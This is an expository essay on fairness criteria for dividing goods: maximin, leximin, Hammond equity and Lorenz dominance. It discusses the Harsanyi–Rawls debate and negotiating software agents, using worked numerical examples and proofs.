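Harsanyi's 1975 review first criticizes maximin as a rule for individual decisions. In his example, you can take a dull, badly paid job in New York or an excellent one in Chicago, but the Chicago job requires a flight with a tiny chance of crashing. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death, so under maximin you should stay in New York, however small the risk. Harsanyi argues that following the rule amounts to treating the worst outcome as certain, or nearly certain.

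In the two-good example, someone who maximises expected utility prefers (4, 4) to (13, 0) if their probability of ending up worst off is above 9/13, or about 69 per cent. For them to prefer (0.01, 1) to (0, 100), the threshold rises to about 99.99 per cent.

*Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) had already separated maximin as a principle of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty. It describes the two as very different things and gives reasons for the principle that don't depend on the rule. If those reasons hold, the Chicago example doesn't count against the principle, since a person may take risks with their own life that they couldn't fairly impose on someone else.

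In one of Harsanyi's counterexamples about distribution, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few more months even with the drug. Harsanyi says the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. But whoever goes without the drug dies soon, so if we measure utility by remaining life, the minimum is about the same either way and maximin doesn't favor either patient. The example works only if the cancer patient is worse off whoever gets the drug, perhaps because we are judging whole lives.

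Suppose a society can use its surplus either to teach higher mathematics to an exceptionally gifted person or to give someone with a severe intellectual disability training that would bring only a minor benefit. The utilities are (90, 10) if it teaches the mathematician and (50, 11) if it trains the other person. Choosing the training lowers the sum from 100 to 61 but raises the minimum from 10 to 11, so maximin selects it. Harsanyi thinks this choice is plainly wrong, and that maximin would require it however much other people had to give up.

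Rawls defended this priority for the worst-off by appealing to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not merely as means. Harsanyi replied that denying someone a resource they have no prior right to does not use them as a means. If it did, the mathematician would have at least as strong a complaint as the worst-off person.

Rawls's direct response to the counterexamples, which Harsanyi quotes in a postscript, is that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", so it isn't a guide to how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. Harsanyi answers that we can easily enlarge the examples. A country must decide whether its health service should favour the patients who would benefit most or those who are most seriously ill, a choice that affects hundreds of thousands of people. He also asks how many people must be affected before a different moral principle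 applies.

This is a good answer if macro and micro differ only in the number of people. But Rawls also restricts what the principle governs, and a health budget is still one policy within a society's institutions. The egalitarian criterion for dividing goods maximises the lowest utility and does nothing else, and Harsanyi shows that this can demand very large sacrifices for very small gains. He doesn't show that institutions designed under all of Rawls's principles together would produce the same bad results.

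Harsanyi accepts that utilitarianism and maximin usually lead to similar policies, and quotes Arrow as saying that maximin would be unacceptable if the consequences really differed. He finds maximin useful as an approximation, for instance in studying taxation, because it requires less detailed comparisons of people's utilities. If a maximin study put the best top tax rate at 50 per cent, he would expect the utilitarian rate to be somewhat lower, though perhaps not by much.

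Endriss and Maudet study software agents that negotiate for their owners, and ask what rules an owner would accept before sending an agent to take part. If several owners have jointly paid for a satellite, each can expect a fair share of its use, which favours the egalitarian criterion. They see little reason for that criterion in online commerce between strangers, where Endriss and colleagues suggest the sum as a measure of overall profit. The number of divisions might also matter. If an owner's agent is equally likely to take either role in each of a thousand divisions like the two-good example, the owner can expect about 6,500 units under the utilitarian rule and exactly 4,000 under the egalitarian one. In a single division, the utilitarian rule gives the owner an even chance of getting nothing.

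## What does leximin add to the minimum?

Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about cases in which raising the lowest utility greatly reduces other people's utility. Maximin has another problem when several allocations share the highest minimum utility. It ranks them equally regardless of how the other agents fare, so it can allow an allocation that wastes every good.

### Waste and blindness

Suppose agents 1 and 2 want only good 1, agent 3 wants only good 2, and nobody wants good 3. Each agent values the good it wants at 1. Agents 1 and 2 can't both have good 1, so at least one of them gets 0, and the minimum is 0 in all 27 allocations. Giving good 2 to agent 1, good 3 to agent 2 and good 1 to agent 3 leaves everyone with 0. Giving good 1 to agent 1, good 3 to agent 2 and good 2 to agent 3 produces utilities (1, 0, 1). The second allocation is better for two agents and worse for nobody, but maximin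 ranks the two equally.

The example comes from *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Bei, Lu and colleagues, 2019), which uses it to show that a maximin allocation can lose all of the available total. Maximin never ranks a dominated allocation above the one that dominates it, since the minimum can't be higher when nobody is better off, but the two can tie.

Allocations with the same minimum can also differ in ways unrelated to waste. In an example from Endriss and colleagues, agent 1 has a utility of 0 without any resources and gains 5 from resource 1 but nothing from resource 2. Agents 2 and 3 start at 6 and 8, and each would gain 1 from resource 1 and 0.5 from resource 2. The minimum is 5 if agent 1 gets resource 1, and 0 otherwise. Once agent 1 has resource 1, resource 2 can go to any of the three agents without changing the minimum.

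| Resource 2 goes to | Utility vector | Lowest utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | (5, 6, 8) | 5 | 19 |
| agent 2 | (5, 6.5, 8) | 5 | 19.5 |
| agent 3 | (5, 6, 8.5) | 5 | 19.5 |

The first row wastes resource 2. The other two rows are both Pareto optimal and have the same sum and the same minimum. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would presumably want the spare half unit to go to agent 2, who has less than agent 3, but maximin depends only on the minimum, which is agent 1's 5.

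### How leximin breaks the ties

When two allocations have the same minimum utility, leximin compares their second-lowest utilities, then their third-lowest, and so on, and the allocation with the higher utility at the first difference ranks higher. Two allocations tie only if their ordered utility vectors are identical. Let u*ₖ be the k-th lowest utility in vector u. Then u ranks above v if, for some k, u*ₖ > v*ₖ and u*ⱼ = v*ⱼ for every j below k.

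All three vectors in the table begin with 5, and their second entries are 6, 6.5 and 6, so leximin ranks giving resource 2 to agent 2 first. In the waste example, 6 of the 27 allocations have the ordered vector (0, 1, 1), 15 have (0, 0, 1) and 6 have (0, 0, 0), and leximin ranks them in that order. Six allocations tie for first because good 1 can go to either agent 1 or agent 2, and the unwanted good can go to anyone. Freeman, Sikdar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods* that there may be several leximin-optimal allocations, but they all produce the same utilities once sorted.

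Under leximin, entries after the first difference don't count. Endriss (2012), in *Fairness and Efficiency Criteria*, compares the ordered vectors (0, 6, 23, 35) and (0, 6, 24, 25). Leximin ranks the second higher because 24 is more than 23, although the best-off agent has 10 less. Under maximin they tie. So leximin does more than remove waste, because it repeats maximin's absolute priority for the lowest position at every position above.

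### Why the winner is Pareto optimal

The allocation that leximin ranks first must have the largest minimum, because any allocation with a larger minimum would rank above it on the first entry.

An allocation that leximin ranks first must also be Pareto optimal. Suppose that allocation B dominates allocation A, and let t be the k-th lowest utility under A. At most k − 1 agents have less than t under A. Nobody is worse off under B, so at most k − 1 agents have less than t under B either, and the k-th lowest utility under B is at least t. This is true for every k, so B's ordered vector is at least as high as A's in every position. B also has the larger total, so the vectors must differ somewhere. B is higher at the first position where they differ, so leximin ranks it above A, and A can't come first.

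Since there are finitely many allocations, at least one always ranks first under leximin. An egalitarian can therefore always get the best minimum without accepting waste.

Freeman and colleagues use a similar argument to show that leximin limits inequality when utilities are additive and every agent places a positive value on every good. Suppose one agent would still be better off than another after losing one of its goods. Giving that good to the worse-off agent would leave both of them above the worse-off agent's old utility without affecting anyone else, so leximin would rank the new allocation higher. At a leximin optimum, therefore, taking any one good from a better-off agent removes its advantage. Maximin doesn't guarantee this. If three such agents share two goods, the minimum is 0 in every allocation, so maximin allows one agent to receive both.

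### A simpler repair, and separability

If waste were the only problem, we could more simply use maximin and break ties by the sum. An allocation that dominates another has at least as high a minimum and a larger sum, so the winner would always be Pareto optimal. In the waste example, this rule picks the same six allocations as leximin.

The trouble with the simpler rule is that its choice can depend on the utility of an agent who has no stake in it. Between (1, 3, 9) and (1, 5, 6), the minimums tie at 1 and the sums are 13 and 12, so the first vector wins. If we add 10 to agent 1's utility in both, the vectors become (11, 3, 9) and (11, 5, 6). The minimums are now 3 and 5, so the second wins. The added utility reverses the choice, even though agent 1 is equally well off either way and only agents 2 and 3 are affected.

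A ranking is separable if, whenever an agent has the same utility under two allocations, changing that utility by the same amount in both leaves their ranking unchanged. Plain maximin is not separable. Endriss gives the vectors (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5), which tie under maximin because both have a minimum of 1. Adding 10 to agent 1's utility turns them into (11, 7, 8) and (11, 3, 5), with minimums of 7 and 3, so maximin now ranks the first higher.

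Leximin ranks the first vector higher both before and after the change. Before it, the first entries tie and the second entries are 7 and 3. After it, the ordered vectors are (7, 8, 11) and (3, 5, 11), so the first entries are 7 and 3. The ranking is the same whatever number agent 1 gets, as long as it is the same in both vectors. Without agent 1, the lists are (7, 8) and (3, 5), and the first has the higher minimum. If agent 1's number is 3 or less, it comes first in both lists, and the second entries are 7 and 3. If it is more than 3, the second list still starts with 3, while the first starts with 7 or agent 1's number, whichever is smaller, and both are more than 3. The same reasoning applies wherever two lists first differ.

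The sum is also separable, since an indifferent agent adds the same amount to both totals. Endriss and colleagues value the property because it lets agents judge a deal locally. Under leximin, agents 2 and 3 can work out which of them should have resource 2 without knowing agent 1's utility. But Endriss warns that separability is a stronger requirement than it seems and may not always be desirable.

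### A ranking without a score

The sum and the minimum each give every utility vector a number, and a higher number means a better vector. No real-valued function represents the leximin ranking of all utility vectors in this way. Endriss proves this for two agents, following a 1988 book by the economist Hervé Moulin.

Suppose there were such a function W. For any number x between 1 and 2, leximin ranks (x, 4) above (x, 3), so W(x, 4) must be greater than W(x, 3). These two values are the ends of an interval for x. If y is greater than x, leximin ranks (y, 3) above (x, 4), so y's interval lies entirely above x's. The intervals therefore never overlap, and they all fit between W(1, 3) and W(2, 4). Only finitely many of them can be longer than 1/10, only finitely many longer than 1/100, and so on, so we could put them all in a list. But there is one interval for every number between 1 and 2,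 and no list, even an infinite one, contains all of those numbers, so W can't exist.

With a finite set of allocations, the difficulty disappears. We can simply number them from worst to best. Endriss describes a more informative score, which adds the lowest utility, α times the second lowest, α² times the third lowest and so on, for some small positive α. With α = 0.1, the allocations in the two-good example score:

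- (4, 4): 4 + 0.4 = 4.4
- (9, 1): 1 + 0.9 = 1.9
- (13, 0): 0 + 1.3 = 1.3
- (0, 5): 0 + 0.5 = 0.5

This is the leximin order, and any α below 1/4 would produce it. But if (100, 0) were also possible, α = 0.1 would be too large, because (100, 0) would score 10 and come first. However small α is, a large enough utility for the better-off agent can outweigh any gain to the worse-off one. Leximin never allows this trade-off, so we can choose a suitable α only after seeing the allocations.

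### Hammond's equity condition

The economist Peter Hammond showed that this refusal to trade follows from a judgement about two agents. Suppose two allocations differ only in the utilities of agents i and j, and i is worse off than j under both. Hammond's equity condition ranks the allocation i prefers at least as high as the other. In symbols, if u and v are the two utility vectors and vᵢ < uᵢ < uⱼ < vⱼ, then u is at least as good as v. The two efficient ways of assigning resource 2 fit this pattern, since 6 < 6.5 < 8 < 8.5. So does Harsanyi's choice between (90, 10) and (50, 11), because the condition ignores how much each agent gains or loses.

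The other two conditions are milder. Anonymity means that swapping utilities between agents doesn't affect the ranking. Strong Pareto means that an allocation is better than any allocation it dominates. According to Bosmans and Ooghe, Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only criterion that satisfies all three. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) state a version with a slightly stronger equity condition, under which the allocation that the worse-off agent prefers must be strictly better. They refer to Hammond's work for the proof. The theorem applies to rankings of all possible utility vectors, not just those in one example.

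In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), Sen gives a short proof for two agents, which we can follow using (9, 1) and (4, 4).

- By anonymity, (9, 1) is exactly as good as (1, 9).
- By Hammond equity, (2, 3) is at least as good as (1, 9), because 1 < 2 < 3 < 9.
- By strong Pareto, (4, 4) is better than (2, 3).

So (4, 4) is better than (9, 1). Whenever one vector has the higher minimum, either it is at least as high in every position or we can find a third vector whose entries lie between the two minimums, as those of (2, 3) lie between 1 and 4. If the minimums are equal, anonymity and strong Pareto are enough to rank the vectors.

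A utilitarian will object to the second step. Moving from (1, 9) to (2, 3) cuts the total from 10 to 5, and the worse-off agent gains only 1. Anyone who thinks (1, 9) is better has to reject Hammond equity, so the theorem gives them no reason to adopt leximin. D'Aspremont and Gevers themselves write of the condition's "extremism", though they allow that some people may find it appealing despite Harsanyi's examples.

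### One agent against many

The conflict grows when the gain requires more than one agent to lose utility. In the next example, four agents with additive utilities share four goods.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The largest sum comes from giving each good to the agent who values it most. Agent 1 gets good 1, agent 3 gets good 2, and agent 4 gets goods 3 and 4. The utilities are (10, 0, 9, 10), which sum to 29.

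For everyone to have more than 0, agent 1 must get good 1. Agent 2 then needs good 2, which leaves agent 3 needing good 3 and agent 4 needing good 4. The utilities are (10, 1, 1, 1), with a sum of 13. This is the only one of the 256 allocations with a positive minimum, so leximin and maximin both choose it. Compared with the allocation that has the largest sum, agent 2 gains 1, while agent 3 loses 8 and agent 4 loses 9, a combined loss of 17. The example belongs to a family in Bei and colleagues in which the share of total utility lost grows with the number of agents.

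Hammond equity covers conflicts between only two agents, but we can reach the same result by applying it twice:

- (10, 0.3, 0.6, 10) is at least as good as (10, 0, 9, 10), because only agents 2 and 3 are affected and 0 < 0.3 < 0.6 < 9.
- (10, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7) is at least as good as (10, 0.3, 0.6, 10), because only agents 2 and 4 are affected and 0.3 < 0.5 < 0.7 < 10.
- (10, 1, 1, 1) is better than (10, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7) by strong Pareto.

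With more agents, we only need more steps. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) proves a general result of this kind. If social choice rests on comparisons of welfare levels and is equitable whenever all but two people are indifferent, then, under standard conditions, it is equitable in the same sense for everyone.

Sen regards this extension as the least acceptable part of leximin. Giving priority to the worse-off person can seem reasonable in a group of two, but Sen doubts that it makes sense in a group of a billion when everyone else's interests point the other way. The sum adds losses across agents, so a gain of 5 to one agent outweighs a loss of 3 to another, but not losses of 3 to each of two others. Under leximin, losses to better-off agents can never outweigh a gain to the worst-off, however many agents lose.

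### The defender's reply

A defender of leximin can question the figure of 17, because it requires measuring agent 2's gain and the other agents' losses in the same units. If we can compare only levels of utility, we know that agent 2 gains, that agents 3 and 4 lose, and that nobody ends up below agent 2, but "a total of 17" has no meaning. Sen accepts this reply for conflicts between two people, where the complaint that a small gain caused a large loss depends on comparing their sizes. The reply also counts against the utilitarian, who could no longer add up the 29 and the 13.

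It doesn't answer the worry about numbers, because we can count two losers and one winner without measuring anything. The defender can reply with another theorem by d'Aspremont and Gevers, which doesn't assume Hammond equity. If only utility levels are comparable, a ranking that is separable, anonymous and strongly Paretian must favor the worse-off agent in every two-agent conflict, or the better-off agent in every one. The second option leads to leximax, which compares the highest utilities first and which hardly anyone would call fair. A critic who wants the number of losers to matter must therefore give up one of the other conditions. Separability is the natural candidate, and Sen criticizes it because the seemingly harmless step of ignoring indifferent agents lets two-agent conflicts decide the outcome for a billion people.

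If gains and losses are comparable, as the numbers in the table suggest, the defender needs a moral argument instead. No single agent loses 17. Agents 3 and 4 end up level with agent 2, whereas maximising the sum leaves agent 2 with nothing because agent 1 values good 1 at 10 instead of 9. This explains why agent 2 has a serious complaint, but not why the complaint should prevail however many agents are in the position of agents 3 and 4. Sen still thinks the two-person case counts against utilitarianism, since even there maximising the sum can favour the better-off person. On that view, a criterion should give the worse-off some priority, but need not let even the smallest gain to one agent outweigh any loss to the others.

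## What can Lorenz dominance decide?

Leximin gives absolute priority to the worse-off, while the utilitarian sum gives them none. We can use Lorenz dominance without deciding how much priority they should have, but it leaves many pairs of allocations unranked.

Let the partial sum Lₖ be the total utility of the k worst-off agents. One allocation Lorenz dominates another if none of its partial sums is lower and at least one is higher. An allocation is Lorenz optimal if no other allocation dominates it. With n agents, L₁ is the lowest utility and Lₙ is the total utility, so a dominating allocation does at least as well by both the egalitarian and the utilitarian criterion.

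With two agents, these are the only two tests. The table applies them to the two-good example.

| Utility vector | L₁ (lowest utility) | L₂ (sum) | Worst-off agent's share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (13, 0) | 0 | 13 | 0% |
| (9, 1) | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| (0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 0% |

All three other allocations Lorenz dominate (0, 5). The first has the same minimum and a larger sum, and the other two have a higher minimum and a larger sum. Among those three, a higher minimum always comes with a lower sum, so none dominates another. Lorenz dominance therefore rules out the allocation that the utilitarian and leximin criteria both rank last, but it doesn't settle the choice among the other three, on which the two criteria disagree.

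Lorenz dominance also does not settle the cases that divided Harsanyi and Rawls. Teaching the mathematician gives (90, 10), with partial sums of 10 and 100, while training the other person gives (50, 11), with partial sums of 11 and 61. In the four-agent example, the utilitarian choice has partial sums of 0, 9, 19 and 29, and the leximin choice has 1, 2, 3 and 13. Neither allocation dominates the other in either case, so someone can accept Lorenz dominance without siding with Harsanyi or Rawls.

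### Totals and shares

The Lorenz curve of incomes plots shares, so we divide each partial sum by the total. Mosler, in *Majorization in Economic Disparity Measures*, calls the version without this division the generalized Lorenz function, but Endriss (2013), in *Reduction of Economic Inequality in Combinatorial Domains*, uses "Lorenz curve" for the undivided sums.

The division matters because shares measure only inequality, as the last column of the table shows. The allocations (13, 0) and (0, 5) have the same curve of shares because the worst-off agent has 0% of the total in both, although the first total is more than twice the second. Comparing shares would also rank (1, 1) above (9, 1), even though agent 1 would lose 8 units and nobody would gain.

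If every outcome has the same total, the two versions agree. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed estate among people whose claims add up to more than the estate. In one example, two people claim 50 and 100 from an estate of 100. Equal awards give them (50, 50), proportional awards about (33.3, 66.7), and a compromise (37.5, 62.5). The total is always 100, so the allocation with the larger minimum dominates, which ranks equal awards first, the compromise second and proportional awards last.

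According to Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), economists saw the Lorenz curve mainly as a description of inequality until 1970, when Anthony Atkinson showed that it ranks one distribution above another exactly when every welfare function in a whole class does. Anthony Shorrocks generalized the criterion in 1983 to compare distributions with different totals. Allocations of indivisible goods usually have different totals, so comparing them requires the generalized version.

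### More agents, more tests

With three agents, L₂ adds a test that neither the minimum nor the sum covers. Suppose three agents have additive utilities for three goods.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Of the 27 allocations, 23 give some good to an agent who places no value on it, so they are not Pareto optimal. The other four all give good 2 to agent 2.

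| Good 1 goes to | Good 3 goes to | Utility vector | L₁ | L₂ | L₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | agent 3 | (1, 1, 10) | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| agent 3 | agent 2 | (0, 5, 6) | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| agent 3 | agent 3 | (0, 1, 16) | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| agent 1 | agent 2 | (1, 5, 0) | 0 | 1 | 6 |

All four are Pareto optimal, but each of the first three Lorenz dominates the last. Each of those three has the largest value in one of the L columns, so none of them dominates another.

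Both the egalitarian and the utilitarian criterion rank (1, 1, 10) above (0, 5, 6), since its minimum and its sum are each higher by 1. Lorenz dominance still doesn't rank the two, because the two worst-off agents together have 2 in the first and 5 in the second. Someone could reasonably prefer the second if they thought that utility above 5 added nothing to the value of an outcome. With each agent's utility capped at 5, the first allocation scores 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 and the second scores 0 + 5 + 5 = 10.

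Lorenz dominance may fail to rank two allocations even when they have the same minimum and the same total. Endriss asks whether (1, 2, 8, 9) or (1, 3, 5, 11) is more equal. Their partial sums are 1, 3, 11, 20 and 1, 4, 9, 20. The first has the larger sum at k = 3 and the second at k = 2, so neither dominates. Moving from the first to the second takes 3 units from the agent with 8, and gives 1 to the agent with 2 and 2 to the agent with 9. This reduces inequality at the bottom and increases it at the top.

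### Which allocations are Lorenz optimal?

Every Lorenz optimal allocation is Pareto optimal. If B Pareto dominates A, then B's ordered vector is at least as high as A's in every position, so every partial sum is at least as large under B. B's total is also larger, so B Lorenz dominates A. The converse is false, since (0, 5) is Pareto optimal but not Lorenz optimal.

Every allocation that leximin ranks first is Lorenz optimal. Suppose B Lorenz dominates A, and let k be the first position at which their partial sums differ. The earlier sums are equal, so the first k − 1 entries of the ordered vectors are equal too. B has the larger k-th partial sum, so its k-th entry is also larger, and leximin ranks B above A. Therefore A can't be an allocation that leximin ranks first.

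At least one allocation with the largest sum is also Lorenz optimal. Among the allocations with the largest sum, let A be one that leximin ranks highest. If an allocation B Lorenz dominated A, its sum would be at least as large, so B would also have the largest sum. But leximin would rank B above A, which contradicts the choice of A.

The other tied allocations may be Lorenz dominated. When Bob and Mary share the wine and the glass, (0, 17) and (12, 5) both have the largest sum, 17, but (12, 5) Lorenz dominates (0, 17) because its minimum is 5 instead of 0. An allocation with the largest minimum can also be Lorenz dominated if others have the same minimum.

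The sum and leximin can select different allocations, as in the two-good example. If each selects only one, both allocations are Lorenz optimal, so Lorenz dominance can't choose between them. In some special problems, one allocation Lorenz dominates all the others and is therefore best by both criteria. Mishra, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Teacher transfers* that such an allocation always exists when the task is to spread schools' remaining teacher shortages as evenly as possible.

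### The Pigou–Dalton principle

The British economists Arthur Pigou (in 1912) and Hugh Dalton (in 1920) proposed that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, provided the transfer isn't so large that it merely reverses their positions. A Pigou–Dalton transfer of utility changes two agents' utilities, keeping their sum the same and narrowing the gap between them.

For example, when three agents share two resources and agent 1 has resource 1, moving resource 2 from agent 3 to agent 2 changes the utilities from (5, 6, 8.5) to (5, 6.5, 8). Agents 2 and 3 still have a combined utility of 14.5, but the gap between them falls from 2.5 to 1.5. The second partial sum rises from 11 to 11.5, while the first and third stay at 5 and 19.5, so the new allocation Lorenz dominates the old one.

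A transfer may leave the poorer agent richer than the other, as long as the gap between them narrows. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations When Valuations Don't Add Up* (2020) requires that the poorer agent gain but end up with less than the richer one had at first. A transfer that changes (2, 8) to (7, 3) qualifies, because the gap falls from 6 to 4.

Every Pigou–Dalton transfer produces a Lorenz improvement. Since Lₖ is the smallest total held by any k agents, we only need to check that after the transfer no group of k agents has less than the old Lₖ.

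- If the group includes both agents or neither, its total is unchanged.
- If it includes only the poorer agent, its total rises.
- If it includes only the richer agent, that agent still has more than the poorer one had before. The group therefore has more than it would have had before the transfer with the poorer agent in the richer one's place, and that earlier total was at least Lₖ.

No partial sum falls, and at least one must rise because the ordered vector has changed.

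The weak Pigou–Dalton principle is that a Pigou–Dalton transfer never makes an outcome worse, and the strong principle is that it makes the outcome better. *Optimal Allocations under Strongly Pigou-Dalton Criteria* (2025) uses the strong form to study how to divide goods. The sum of utilities and maximin satisfy only the weak principle, because a transfer doesn't change the sum, and maximin ignores transfers between agents who are both above the minimum. Leximin satisfies the strong principle.

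The Pigou–Dalton principle is much less demanding than Hammond equity, which lets a worse-off agent's gain of 1 outweigh a better-off agent's loss of 40. In a Pigou–Dalton transfer, the better-off agent loses exactly what the worse-off agent gains. A utilitarian can accept the weak principle but sees no reason to accept the strong one, since diminishing marginal utility supports transferring money, not utility itself.

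### The equivalence theorem

Lorenz dominance is closely connected to these transfers and to a large class of welfare functions. In the theorem that connects them, a function g is increasing if it never falls, and concave if equal increases in utility never add more at higher levels than at lower ones. For any two utility vectors u and v with n agents each, the following conditions are equivalent:

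- Lₖ(u) ≥ Lₖ(v) for every k from 1 to n.
- g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ) ≥ g(v₁) + … + g(vₙ) for every increasing concave function g.
- min(u₁, c) + … + min(uₙ, c) ≥ min(v₁, c) + … + min(vₙ, c) for every cap c.
- We can get from v to u by a finite series of Pigou–Dalton transfers and Pareto improvements, letting agents exchange utilities where necessary.

The mathematicians G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya developed the underlying theory in 1929 and 1934. According to Mosler, their results entered economics only in the late 1960s. Atkinson's paper was one of the first to use them. Aaberge et al. (2017) report that the journal had already accepted it when Atkinson learned that Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969. Hervé Moulin's chapter *Social welfare orderings*, from the 1988 book, covers the version with transfers and Pareto improvements.

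If the first condition holds, we can reach u from v by redistributing the existing total and then adding to it. For example, u = (0, 6, 6) has partial sums of 0, 6 and 12, while v = (0, 0, 10) has 0, 0 and 10. Transferring 4 units from the third agent to the second turns v into (0, 4, 6), and raising the second agent's utility by 2 then gives u. Neither step lowers the sum of g over the agents if g is increasing and concave, because the transfer raises g for the poorer agent by at least as much as it lowers g for the richer one, and the second step is a Pareto improvement.

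The caps show why the converse holds. Suppose that Lₖ(v) is larger than Lₖ(u) for some k, and let the cap c be v's k-th lowest utility. The capped sum for v is then exactly Lₖ(v) + (n − k)c, because the k lowest utilities count in full and the other n − k count as c each. The capped sum for u is at most Lₖ(u) + (n − k)c, so it is smaller than v's. For (0, 5, 6) and (1, 1, 10), the partial sums at k = 2 are 5 and 2, and the cap is 5, the second-lowest utility in the first vector, which produced the scores of 10 and 7.

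We can also think of a cap as a poverty line. The Aix-Marseille School of Economics describes the equivalent test for incomes as a reduction in poverty at every possible line, where poverty is the total shortfall, or the minimum amount needed to bring everyone up to the line. With a line at 5, (1, 1, 10) has a shortfall of 4 + 4 = 8, while (0, 5, 6) has a shortfall of 5. The second allocation has the smaller shortfall for every line between 2 and 9. The first does better for positive lines below 2 and for lines above 9, so neither dominates.

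Concave functions can select allocations that no positive weights select, such as (9, 1) in the two-good example. If we cap each agent's utility at 9 and add the two, the allocations score 9 for (13, 0), 10 for (9, 1), 8 for (4, 4) and 5 for (0, 5). The allocation (9, 1) comes first because the cap removes 4 units from (13, 0) and none from (9, 1).

Mosler interprets the concave functions using a choice much like the one behind Harsanyi's veil. Someone with an equal chance of being each agent evaluates each position by g and takes the average, and g is concave if the person is risk-averse. On this reading, one allocation Lorenz dominates another only if every risk-averse person finds it at least as good. Harsanyi's chooser uses g(u) = u, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities already reflect risk aversion and a concave g would count it twice. The wider class of functions is useful to people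 who reject that argument or aren't sure what the utility numbers measure.

The theorem also shows that Lorenz dominance can be justified from few assumptions. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013) describes it as the smallest transitive relation that respects both Pareto dominance and Pigou–Dalton transfers. (A relation is transitive if, whenever u is better than v and v is better than w, u is better than w.) Anyone who accepts transitivity and these two principles for all utility vectors must accept every ranking Lorenz dominance gives, but needs another principle to rank the pairs it leaves unranked.

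### When no allocation provides the next step

The series of transfers and improvements in the theorem passes through intermediate utility vectors that may not correspond to any allocation when goods are indivisible. Endriss calls the space of feasible vectors "sparse" and notes that if some allocation gives utilities of (3, 32, 4), we can't assume that another gives everyone 13.

The two-good example already has this problem. We could get from (0, 5) to (4, 4) by transferring one unit of utility from agent 2 to agent 1 and then raising agent 1's utility by 3, but no allocation gives the intermediate point (1, 4). No other first step from (0, 5) is possible either, because no other allocation has a sum of 5 and none Pareto dominates (0, 5).

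Endriss avoids this difficulty by relaxing the definition of a Pigou–Dalton transfer. The gap between the two agents' utilities must still narrow, but the sum may rise. Moving directly from (0, 5) to (4, 4) then counts as a transfer. Such moves are still Lorenz improvements, because the lower of the two utilities rises whenever the gap narrows and the sum doesn't fall.

Even with this change, some Lorenz improvements remain out of reach. In a counterexample from Endriss and colleagues, three agents share two resources.

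| | Resource 1 | Resource 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Agent 3 starts with both resources, so the utilities are (0, 0, 10). Giving resource 1 to agent 1 and resource 2 to agent 2 would produce (6, 6, 0), which sorts to (0, 6, 6) and Lorenz dominates the starting point. No Pareto improvement is possible, because every other allocation leaves agent 3 with less than 10. A transfer between agent 3 and one other agent can't produce a Lorenz improvement either, because it reduces their combined utility from 10 to at most 7. Reaching (6, 6, 0) therefore requires a deal that involves all three agents at once.

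This matters most when a group can improve its allocation only through such steps, as when software agents negotiate one deal at a time. The agents would stay at (0, 0, 10) although a better allocation exists. The allocation (6, 6, 0) still ranks above (0, 0, 10), provided we also apply the principles to infeasible vectors such as (0, 4, 6). Someone who applied them only to feasible allocations could accept both principles and still reject that ranking.

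Even with only two agents, Pareto improvements and Pigou–Dalton transfers can fail to reach a Lorenz-dominating allocation. If Bob has the glass and Mary has the wine, their utilities are (3, 7). Swapping gives (12, 5), which Lorenz dominates (3, 7) because its minimum and its sum are both higher. But the swap isn't a Pareto improvement, because Mary loses 2, and it isn't a Pigou–Dalton transfer, because the gap grows from 4 to 7. Neither kind of change leads from (3, 7) to any other allocation, so Bob and Mary can't reach (12, 5) indirectly.

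These two examples involve synergies, but the problem also arises with additive utilities, even if every agent values each good at 0 or 1. Endriss and Maudet state a theorem, repeated by Endriss and colleagues, that in this case agents who move one good at a time by Pareto improvements or Pigou–Dalton transfers always end at a Lorenz optimal allocation. The theorem is false as stated. Suppose agent 1 wants only good 1, agent 2 wants goods 1 and 2, and agent 3 wants goods 2 and 3. If agent 2 holds good 1 and agent 3 holds the other two, the utilities are (0, 1, 2). Every good is with someone who wants it, so no Pareto improvement is possible. Moving good 1 to agent 1 gives (1, 0, 2), and moving good 2 to agent 2 gives (0, 2, 1). Each move reverses a gap of 1 without narrowing it, so neither is a Pigou–Dalton transfer. Making both moves would give (1, 1, 1), which Lorenz dominates the starting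 point.

The proof assumes that moving a good from a richer agent to a poorer one who also wants it always narrows the gap, but it doesn't when the richer agent is only one unit ahead. In this example, the agents would no longer be stuck if the rules also let two of them exchange utility levels. They could first move good 1, giving (1, 0, 2), and then move good 2 from agent 3 to agent 2, which does narrow the gap.

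In *Minimising inequality in multiagent resource allocation*, Schneckenburger, Dorn and Endriss (2022) study agents who negotiate to reduce inequality, measured by an index that Atkinson proposed. They show that reaching the least unequal allocation can require deals among many agents at once, even if all the agents have the same utility function.

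## How do the criteria rank nine allocations of two resources?

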